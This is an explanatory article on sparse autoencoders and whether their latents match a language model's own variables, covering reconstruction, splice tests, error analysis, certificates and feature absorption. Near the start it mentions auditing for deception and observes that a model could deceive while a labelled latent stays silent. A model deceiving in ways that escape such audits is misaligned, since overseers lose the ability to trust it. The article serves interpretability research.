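# Whether sparse autoencoder features are faithful to a model's internal computation

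## What a sparse autoencoder does and what it would mean for it to be faithful

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, in a form that people can read more easily. A language model processes text by passing long lists of numbers from layer to layer, and a single number rarely means anything on its own. An SAE turns each list into a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Many of these directions have a recognisable theme, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. Since 2023, SAEs have become a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

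An SAE learns only to copy the model's internal state, and a set of directions can yield a good copy without being the quantities that the model itself computes with. This matters to anyone who wants to audit a model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) calls it an "ambitious dream" of the field to list all of a model's features and so guarantee that the model is free of dangerous behaviour such as deception. If the directions are not the model's own, the one labelled "deception" can stay at zero while the model deceives through something that the dictionary divides up differently or leaves out.

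### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a vector of numbers for each token at each layer. These numbers are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots, the main vector at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer in two steps:

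h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn, the attention module, moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the token's initial representation plus the outputs of all earlier layers. In Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, the vector has 512 numbers.

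A direction in this space is a fixed pattern across the 512 numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents a concept by a direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Under this hypothesis, an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since researchers have found representations that no single direction captures.

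The natural directions to try first are individual neurons, the coordinates of the hidden layer inside an MLP. Many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Findings like this turned many researchers away from neurons, although later work has given reasons to reconsider them.

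The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built small models in which this happens and could fully explain the polysemantic neurons in them. Overlap does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the counting argument with an example of three colours represented by two neurons. There are too few neurons for each colour to have its own, so at least one neuron must respond to more than one colour.

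Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that case perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two features, the network always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, even though the network has no superposition. Polysemantic neurons are therefore weak evidence for superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) leaves open whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

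### Encoding and decoding an activation

If activations really are sparse sums of many overlapping directions, it might be possible to recover the directions from the activations alone. An SAE attempts this in two steps:

z = f(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = W_dec z

Here x is the activation. The encoder matrix W_enc has one row for each latent, the basic unit of the SAE. (Much of the literature calls latents "features", but Sharkey and colleagues point out that this word has several meanings.) For each latent, the encoder computes how well x matches the latent's row and adds a bias from b. The function f then sets most of the results to zero, giving z, the list of latent activations. Each column of the decoder matrix W_dec is the decoder direction of one latent, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation. Most published versions also add a constant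 vector.

A sparse autoencoder normally has many more latents than its input has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4.

Training adjusts both matrices and the bias to lower a loss with two terms:

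loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the copy. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latent activations multiplied by a constant λ. This penalty pushes the SAE to use few latents.

For example, let x = (2.0, 0.3), and suppose an SAE has three latents with decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, with a bias of −0.4 for each latent. The dot products of these directions with x are 2.0, 0.3 and −1.44, and adding the bias gives 1.6, −0.1 and −1.84. If f is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, then z = (1.6, 0, 0) and x̂ = (1.6, 0). The reconstruction error is (0.4, 0.3), with a squared length of 0.25. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16, so the loss is 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

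An SAE can lower the L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by lengthening decoder directions and scaling down their latents to match. For example, doubling the first decoder direction to (2, 0) and halving its latent to 0.8 would halve the penalty. Most SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length one. The penalty also makes active latents smaller than the values that fit best. If only the first latent is available, a value of 2.0 fits x best, but 1.95 minimises the loss.

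Researchers summarise a trained SAE with two numbers. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the mean squared reconstruction error to the mean squared distance of the activations from their average. It is 0 for an SAE that always returns the average activation and 1 for an SAE that reconstructs every activation exactly.

Several variants of the design come up again and again in the literature, and they differ mainly in how they keep L0 low:

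- ReLU SAEs keep every positive value and rely on the L1 penalty for sparsity.
- TopK SAEs, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keep the k largest values for each activation and need no penalty.
- BatchTopK SAEs apply the same budget to a whole batch, so that one token can use more than k latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU SAEs, from *Jumping Ahead* (2024), give each latent its own learned threshold, pass a value through unchanged if it clears the threshold, and penalise the number of active latents directly.
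- Matryoshka SAEs, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), train nested dictionaries of increasing size, each of which must reconstruct the activation by itself.

In the small example above, if the biases were zero, TopK with k = 1 or JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.4 would give the first latent its full value of 2.0 and reduce the squared error to 0.09.

None of these changes touches the feature of the loss that matters most for faithfulness. Every term involves only x, x̂ and z. Nothing in it refers to what the model's later layers do with the activation. Suppose the next layer ignores the first coordinate of x and multiplies the second by ten. It would compute 3 from the original activation and 0 from the ReLU reconstruction, which has lost the only part that counted. Suppose instead that the next layer ignores the second coordinate. The loss is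 0.41 either way. (Transcoders, which learn to predict a layer's output from its input, have a different target.)

### Four claims about a trained SAE

Someone who says an SAE works may mean that it reproduces the model's activations, that it preserves the model's outputs, that people can describe its latents, or that its latents match model variables. A model variable is a quantity that the original network represents and its later layers use. Only the claim about model variables concerns faithfulness to the model's computation.

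*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies, draws slightly different distinctions among four properties. Recoverability is whether the SAE finds the structure that someone has specified it should find. Semantic interpretability is whether the description of a latent makes predictions that distinguish it from alternatives. Mechanistic faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses, and behavioural utility is success at a stated task. The four can agree, according to the survey, "but their definitions do not imply agreement".

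Reproduction is the easiest claim to check, by running the SAE on fresh activations and reporting explained variance and L0. However, it is poor evidence for any other claim. Gao and colleagues point to the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE that uses one latent per token. With a latent for every possible activation, it would reproduce activations perfectly, but its dictionary would have no structure. Recoverability therefore needs a separate test. A direct test is possible only on artificial data, where the experimenter knows which directions generated the activations, because nobody knows those directions for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues report one experiment on artificial data with 128 generating directions, in which a TopK SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 and 23.4% at k = 50.

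Researchers check that an SAE preserves outputs by splicing its reconstruction into the running model and measuring how much worse the model's predictions get. This test takes the later layers into account. But a close enough reconstruction will preserve the outputs regardless of which directions the SAE used to build it, so Gao and colleagues' structureless SAE would pass perfectly.

Labeling latents requires a different kind of evidence. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as weakly supported if it rests on selected examples of text that activates the latent. Support is moderate if the label predicts the latent's activity on unseen text, and stronger if it also survives counterexamples and separates the latent from similar ones. The stricter tests matter because overly broad labels can score well. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop".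 An automated method gave the explanation "stop" a high score, although it covers far too much. Even an exact label may describe a pattern in the data that has no bearing on what the network does. Bricken and colleagues warn that this could happen in theory because an SAE trains on activations.

A latent counts as a model variable only if changing it changes something downstream, so the evidence has to come from interventions. On the survey's scale, a behavioural change without adequate controls is weak evidence, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect is moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also requires inputs that differ only in the relevant meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of whether the effect came through another route.

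Lamsiyah and colleagues show why that last requirement is needed with a three-coordinate example, based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues from 2024. The model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates. Input A produces the activation (2, 0, 1) and input B produces (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0, and the difference comes entirely from the third coordinate. Suppose we copy A's component along the direction that points equally along the first two coordinates into B. B's activation becomes (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, the same as A's. The direction distinguishes the two inputs and switches the output as predicted, but the model doesn't use it to tell them apart, because the first coordinate never affects the output and the second is zero on both inputs until the experimenter changes it.

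Interventions can also miss a latent that the model uses, because removing it may change nothing if the model has a redundant pathway.

Utility is somewhat separate from faithfulness. A latent is useful for classifying text or controlling a model's behaviour if it beats simpler methods given the same information. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can stay useful for control even when the mechanistic reading of it fails.

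### Why the early papers expected the claims to go together

Cunningham and colleagues assumed that each activation is a sparse sum of unknown vectors, which they called "ground truth network features", and tried to learn a dictionary with a close match for every one of them. They cited experimental and theoretical evidence that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the vectors that generated a dataset. If their assumption holds, a sparse and accurate reconstruction is a sign that the SAE has found the network's own features. Replacing activations with their reconstructions should then do little harm to the model's performance, since nothing the model uses is missing. The latents should also be easier to describe than neurons, because each stands for one feature instead of a mixture.

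The first results were consistent with this view. Automated scoring rated the latents as more interpretable than neurons or the directions found by standard statistical methods, though this advantage nearly disappeared by the final layer. On a task that involves identifying who receives an object in a sentence, changing the model's answer required editing fewer latents than principal components. One latent fired on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the model's predicted probability of a following "s", as in "let's".

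Bricken and colleagues preferred an SAE to more powerful methods of dictionary learning because those methods might extract features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition. They also argued that, because the training loss does not include a latent's downstream effects, sensible downstream effects would be independent evidence that the latent plays a role in the model's computation. Their best-known example is a latent for Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

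This is good evidence about that latent but weaker evidence about dictionaries in general, because Bricken and colleagues chose their detailed cases for ease of analysis and their model had one layer, so a latent's effect on the output was close to linear. In a deep model, many nonlinear steps separate a latent from the output. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would converge on an idealised set of "true features", but took no position on whether models are really composed of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

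Cunningham and colleagues found that as they varied the penalty, accuracy traded off smoothly against sparsity, with no bend in the curve to mark a natural number of active latents. They took this as some evidence that no single correct decomposition exists. The reconstructions were also lossy. Substituting them for the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

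## Running the model on reconstructed activations

To splice an SAE into a language model, a researcher runs the model on some text up to the SAE's layer, computes the reconstruction x̂ of each token's activation x, and replaces x with x̂. The remaining layers, with their weights unchanged, then run on x̂ and give a probability for every possible next token. The difference between these probabilities and the original model's measures what the SAE has lost. Most published tests replace the activations at every token position but at only one layer.

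Unlike explained variance, splicing weighs an error by its effect on the later layers. (Experiments that edit single latents often add the reconstruction error back, so that the model runs exactly as before until the edit. A splice test leaves the error out, because the damage it does is the thing to measure.)

### Scoring a splice

Most scores are based on cross-entropy loss. At each position in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. Researchers average this over many tokens and measure it in nats. The added cross-entropy is the spliced model's loss minus the original model's. An increase of 0.3 nats means the probability of the correct token has typically fallen to 74% of its old value, for instance from 0.50 to 0.37. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the rise from 25 to 40 that Cunningham and colleagues found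 in Pythia-70M is an increase of 0.47 nats in loss.

Added cross-entropy depends only on the token that came next, so it can miss changes in the rest of the distribution. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the two distributions in full:

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the original model's probability for token i and qᵢ is the spliced model's. The sum is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. Suppose the original model gives 0.2 to the correct token, 0.7 to a second token and 0.1 to a third, and the spliced model gives them 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. Both models have a loss of about 1.61 nats, so the added cross-entropy is zero. But the KL divergence is 1.17 nats, because the most probable token has changed.

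Neither number tells a reader whether the damage is large or small. Many papers therefore report "loss recovered", which places the spliced model on a scale between two extremes. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines it as

loss recovered = 1 − (L_spliced − L_original) / (L_zero − L_original)

where L_zero is the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. An SAE that always returns zeros scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

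Suppose a hypothetical model has a loss of 3.0 originally, 3.3 with the SAE spliced in, and 10 with the activation set to zero. The loss recovered is 1 − 0.3/7, or 96%, even though 0.3 nats is roughly the gap on a standard training corpus between the Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The score is high because the baseline is so bad. Setting the residual stream to zero deletes everything the earlier layers have computed, so even a rough copy does much better. If the loss with zeros were 15, the same splice would score 97.5%.

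Gao and colleagues made this objection and proposed another measure, the pretraining compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the spliced one. When they spliced their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss corresponded to only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Compute-equivalent loss is easier to interpret, but calculating it requires knowing how loss falls with compute in the relevant family of models, and outsiders rarely have that information for a commercial system. It also still measures average loss, so GPT-4 running on reconstructed activations may not have the same abilities as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

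Among SAEs of the same design, lower reconstruction error goes with less damage to the model's predictions when the reconstructions replace the original activations. Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relationship between squared error and both KL divergence and added cross-entropy when they held L0 fixed and varied only the dictionary size. The relationship broke down when they changed the number of active latents after training. Some of the damage that remains after training on squared error is avoidable. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, cut the added cross-entropy by 20–50% by including KL divergence in the loss for a short final stretch of training.

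### Comparison with random errors

If an SAE kept what the model uses and dropped the rest, its errors would change the model's predictions less than random errors of the same size. In 2024 the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested this on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers. Over about two million tokens, Gurnee ran the later layers on each activation's SAE reconstruction, and separately on a random point at the same distance from the activation. At every layer, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions more than the random point did, with a KL divergence from the original predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as high.

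The whole distribution of KL values had shifted, so a few extreme tokens could not account for the gap. The gap also did not depend on errors building up over the text. When Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, the divergence at that token was still more than twice as high for the reconstruction.

However, Gurnee drew the random direction uniformly from all directions in a 768-dimensional space, whereas real activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Much of the random step is therefore along directions in which activations rarely vary, and the later layers may be less sensitive to those. A fair comparison needs random steps that are more like the differences between real activations.

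An earlier attempt by Heimersheim and Mendel used such steps but moved from the original activation towards another one. This subtracts part of the original activation, which has a strong effect of its own. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) avoided this by adding a step of the right length in the direction of the difference between two other activations. They did this with pairs of real activations and with pairs of artificial ones that had the same mean and covariance.

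Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's result when they used evenly random noise as the baseline, but the gap mostly closed with the new baselines. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values had nearly the same KL divergence as the covariance-matched noise. The match was worse at some other layers, and they did not explain why. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) describe the follow-up work as showing that the effect disappears, a somewhat stronger claim than Lee and Heimersheim make.

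The better baselines show that SAE errors are not unusually harmful, but they don't show that the errors are harmless. At layer 6, the SAE's error affects the model about as much as a typical difference of the same length between two activations. If the SAE had lost only the unimportant parts of the activation, its error should have done less damage than this baseline. Lee and Heimersheim also found that, for ordinary SAEs, errors of the same length do more damage when the SAE is sparser. Lowering L0 therefore seems to do more damage than the increase in squared error suggests.

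Other evidence suggests that reconstructions resemble ordinary activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) gradually moved one activation towards another and recorded when the model's output changed abruptly. Moving towards an SAE reconstruction gave nearly the same pattern as moving towards a real activation, with a small systematic shift that the paper attributes to lost information.

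Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, more recently repeated Gurnee's comparison on a larger model, OpenLLaMA-3B. The SAE explained 86.4% of the variance, but its reconstructions produced a KL divergence 2.99 times that of random noise. Claflin argues that an SAE represents which concepts are present but misses how they interact. Adding a module that predicts the SAE's error from its latents and the products of pairs of latents reduced the factor to 2.1. Almost all of the improvement came from the module's linear part, a further weighted sum of the same latents, which reduced the divergence by 29.8%, while the products reduced it by 0.9%. Like Gurnee, Claflin compared against evenly random noise, so the same objection applies to the factor of three.

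### What the error consists of

Researchers sometimes use "dark matter" to mean the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct. A larger SAE should fix this if the missing part is mostly features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet, but more latents may not help if some of it is of a different kind.

Engels and colleagues tried to separate these cases by measuring how much of the error a linear function of the activation can predict. Suppose an activation is the sum of three features with perpendicular directions, and the SAE has latents for only two. The error is then exactly the third feature's contribution, and a linear map can recover it by projecting the activation onto the third direction. If the SAE instead has a latent for the third feature but sets it to zero whenever the feature's strength is below 0.4, the error equals the feature's strength below 0.4 and is zero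 above that, which no linear map can reproduce.

They applied the idea to hundreds of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. For each SAE, they fitted the best linear map from activations to errors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000. These maps explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vectors. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. Large SAEs also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

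Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. At the middle layers they examined, linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given L0. At some other layers, nonlinear error also fell somewhat. They infer that the part of the linear error that shrinks consists of absent features, meaning features that a larger SAE would learn. This divides the error into three components: absent features, linear error that remains even in very wide SAEs, and nonlinear error. The boundary between the first two depends on extrapolating these trends to SAEs that nobody has trained.

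#### The constant term in the scaling law

The work started from an oddity in Gao and colleagues' results. They had fitted a formula for the squared error of an SAE with n latents, of which k are active at a time. In the notation of *The Geometric Wall* (2026), it reads

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k)

The first term falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. B(k) does not depend on n, so widening the dictionary cannot remove this error at a given level of sparsity. Gao and colleagues had not expected such a term, but including it made the formula fit much better.

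With the constants fitted for GPT-4, the error that would remain in an infinitely wide SAE is B(k) = exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k), where k is the number of active latents and error is measured as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. B falls slowly as k grows, from 0.20 at k = 32 to about 0.18 at k = 128. The other term in the error formula is about 0.05 at 16 million latents, so for k = 128 the formula predicts a total error of 0.23, more than three quarters of it from B. The formula holds only when k is small compared with the length of the activation vector, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches that length.

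Gao and colleagues suggested that activations might contain unstructured noise. Engels and colleagues proposed a more general model, in which an activation is a sparse sum of feature directions plus a dense remainder that no small set of directions can capture. The SAE's error then has three sources:

error = dense remainder + error introduced by the SAE + features not yet learned

The dense remainder and the introduced error stay roughly constant as the dictionary grows, which would explain the constant term. Engels and colleagues tested whether their method could tell the sources of error apart by using SAE reconstructions as artificial activations, whose directions they knew, and adding known amounts of noise. Their estimate of the dense remainder correlated at 0.98 with the noise they added to the activations, and their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise they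 added to the SAE's output. The method did not behave as expected on activations built from random vectors, so it seems to rely on some structure in real dictionaries. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the model as a proposed explanation rather than an identified decomposition of real activations.

Engels and colleagues tested whether nonlinear error affects the model's predictions or is harmless noise. They spliced in the reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear component of the error and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each component restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with linear error perhaps doing slightly better, so the model's predictions depend on both. If the nonlinear error stays constant, wider SAEs at the same L0 will still lose performance to it in every splice test.

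Better encoding doesn't seem to remove nonlinear error either. Engels and colleagues kept a set of trained decoder directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a search procedure that picks latents for each activation. Total unexplained variance fell by 3–5%, but nonlinear error hardly changed. They also trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. These differences are in the expected direction, but they are small given that the two kinds of error are supposed to be fundamentally different.

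#### Later work on the remainder

Several later papers examine what a sparse dictionary might be missing. One possibility is features with more than one dimension. For example, if a model represents the days of the week as points around a circle, an SAE needs many latents to cover the circle piece by piece. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a mathematical model of how an SAE divides its latents between such structures, called manifolds, and examines whether they could take up capacity that should have gone to other features. *The Geometric Wall* also relates manifolds to differences between layers in the scaling law, which Gao and colleagues had fitted at a single layer.

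The unexplained remainder may also include signals that are present most of the time. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no such latents, which suggests that the frequent activity comes from the model and not from SAE training. Some of the original latents tracked a token's position in the text, and others affected how confident the model's predictions were. These results support the idea that activations contain non-sparse signals, but the SAEs had captured these ones, so they can't be the unexplained remainder.

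The text an SAE is trained on also affects its error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compares SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose SAEs, both for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left a smaller error, and a larger share of it was nonlinear. We would expect this if linear error consists largely of features missing from the dictionary, because a dictionary for a narrower subject can include more of that subject's features.

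Figures for dark matter from different papers are hard to compare because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, researchers have used the term for several different quantities. An SAE that leaves 20% of the variance unexplained hasn't necessarily lost 20% of the model's performance, let alone 20% of its computation.

### A guarantee based on splicing

A splice test measures loss on a sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, turned the test into a guarantee about new text from the same source. They bound the original model's expected loss, R(M), by a sum of three terms:

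R(M) ≤ R(h) + ε + Δη

The first term is the expected loss of a restricted proxy, h, which is the spliced model limited to latents that were active somewhere in a calibration sample of 2.24 million tokens. The reconstruction loss gap, ε, is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the ordinary spliced model. In the last term, which covers missing latents, η is the probability that a new input needs a latent outside the calibration pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss this could cause. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average every prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary.

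The proof first notes that the original model's loss can exceed the spliced model's by at most the gap between them, which gives the term ε. The spliced model and the restricted proxy are identical unless an input needs a missing latent, and then they differ by at most Δ, which gives the term Δη. For an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the bound's three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits (a bit is 0.69 nats), or about 7.17 in total. Researchers estimate all three from a finite sample, so the certificate adds a margin that shrinks as the sample grows. With 10,000 samples, the certificate is 7.92 bits. A stricter version, which holds for every possible pool of the same size, gives 13.74 bits.

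Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary, which is 16.97 bits for Llama-3-8B. All three models they tested passed, even on the stricter version. GPT-2 Small needed 2,000 samples, Gemma-2B about 3,000 and Llama-3-8B about 5,000. These sample counts cannot be used to rank the models, because the SAEs and layers also differed.

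The threshold is very lenient. The proxy's loss is roughly the original loss plus the gap, and the bound then adds the gap again. Leaving aside missing latents, the bound is therefore about R(M) + 2ε. Llama's own loss in this set-up is 5.29 bits, so a splice could add almost 6 bits and still pass. In the layer-by-layer results for Llama, the bound with unlimited data falls below 16.97 from layer 20 onwards:

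| Llama-3-8B layer | Reconstruction loss gap (bits) | Same top token as the original | Bound with unlimited data (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 8 | 9.86 | 0.0% | 25.24 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 18.1% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 46.6% | 10.72 |
| 28 | 2.56 | 49.6% | 10.55 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

At layer 20, the certificate is informative even though the spliced model's most likely next token matches the original model's only 36% of the time. The certificate's separate terms are more useful than the pass mark because they show whether a certificate is weak because the reconstruction is poor or because the calibration sample missed too many latents.

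Later layers are easier to certify in Llama because the reconstruction causes a smaller initial disturbance there, and the disturbance grows less on the way to the output. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found this by tracing the reconstruction's effects through the network one layer at a time. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.2% when the reconstruction was spliced in at layer 30, and to 27.3% at layer 4, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In GPT-2 Small, however, the choice of layer made little difference to the basic certificate.

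Part of the damage in Llama comes from the test itself. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed 64 active latents per token in every model to make the comparison more uniform, but the Llama SAEs were trained with 192. The results therefore probably understate how well those SAEs work as designed.

The certificate concerns only the model's predictive loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal explicitly limit "faithfulness" to this sense, excluding the meaning or causal role of individual latents. Measuring the original model directly gives a better bound on its loss (5.50 bits, compared with 7.92 through the SAE), so the SAE route is useful only as a test of the reconstruction.

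### From the whole reconstruction to single latents

A good splice score shows that, on the text tested, the reconstruction keeps most of what the later layers use to predict the next token. If a reconstruction fails this test, no explanation built from its latents alone can fully account for the model's predictions. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, accordingly treats the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as "necessary but not sufficient" for judging them.

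Even for the whole reconstruction, the score is an average and can hide rare failures. Suppose an SAE destroys a behaviour that matters on one token in 100,000, raising the loss on each of those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss rises by 0.00005 nats, which no one would notice. An auditor looking for rare but dangerous behaviour would need to run the splice test on text where that behaviour occurs.

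The score is much weaker evidence about any single latent, because the later layers receive only the sum x̂. For example, an SAE can reconstruct the activation (10, 0) using one latent with direction (1, 0) and value 10. It can also use two latents with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with value 6.25. Both reconstructions are exact, so both get a perfect splice score. But removing one latent from the pair leaves (5, 3.75) or (5, −3.75). The second coordinate was zero in the model and is now large, so the removal may do a lot of damage even though the model never represented either latent separately.

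In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found something similar in real models. Language models often produce enormous values in a few coordinates at certain tokens, so a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variance in the activations. TopK SAEs tend to rebuild this direction from many partly aligned latents whose other components cancel out, and SAEs trained with different random seeds use different sets of latents. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the spliced model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

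Adding a penalty on the size of latent activations raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match in another run from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. Someone comparing the SAEs on those two measures alone would have had no reason to prefer either one.

Further training can also change an SAE's latents without changing how well it reconstructs activations. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. Reconstruction error stopped improving by about the 20th pass through the data. At that point, decoder directions from different runs were no more similar than random ones, but they kept becoming more similar for over 1,000 passes.

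Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tested whether the identity of the latents matters. They kept every active latent's value but assigned it to another latent's decoder direction, using the same random reassignment throughout. The loss gap rose sharply in all three models. This shows that the encoder and decoder have to match. It doesn't show that each direction is a model variable because, as they point out, a dictionary that nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to the shuffling.

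Improving the splice score does not reliably improve the latents. Karvonen's short extra training removed up to half of the added cross-entropy, but the SAEs improved on only some of SAEBench's tests of their latents and got worse on others.

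## Why accurate sparse reconstruction can miss the model's own variables

An SAE can reconstruct every activation exactly, use very few latents, and still give the wrong account of what the model computes with. Two perpendicular directions of length one, p and c, are enough to show this. Suppose p sometimes occurs by itself but c occurs only together with p. For example, p could mean "begins with S" and c could mean "is the word *short*". The only activations are then p and p + c, and both of these dictionaries reconstruct them exactly:

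A = {p, c}

B = {p, (p + c)/√2}

| Activation | Latents in A | Latents in B | L0 in A | L0 in B | L1 cost in A | L1 cost in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| p + c | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |

If the two activations are equally common, dictionary B has an average L0 of 1 and an average L1 norm of 1.21. Both averages are 1.5 for dictionary A, so training for sparsity favours B. An ordinary ReLU encoder can compute B's latents by taking dot products with p − c, which gives 1 for the first activation and 0 for the second, and with √2c, which gives 0 and then 1.41.

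Suppose the next layer depends only on the amount of p, which is 1 in both activations. B's first latent has the right decoder direction, but it is zero on p + c, even though the model still uses p there. An auditor who labelled this latent "begins with S" would conclude that the model wasn't using the first letter of "short". Removing the latent from p + c would change nothing, because the second latent supplies p. A splice test can't reveal the problem either, because both reconstructions are perfect.

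Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this feature absorption, because the specific latent has absorbed the general direction. They prove that absorption reduces the L1 penalty. Their proof interpolates between the two dictionaries using a number δ between 0 and 1. The encoder directions are p − δc and c, and the decoder directions are p and c + δp. The reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 penalty for p + c is 2 − δ, so the loss falls as absorption increases. They let the second decoder direction grow longer than one. If its length is fixed at one, as in most SAEs, the penalty is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls as δ increases, from 2 to 1.41.

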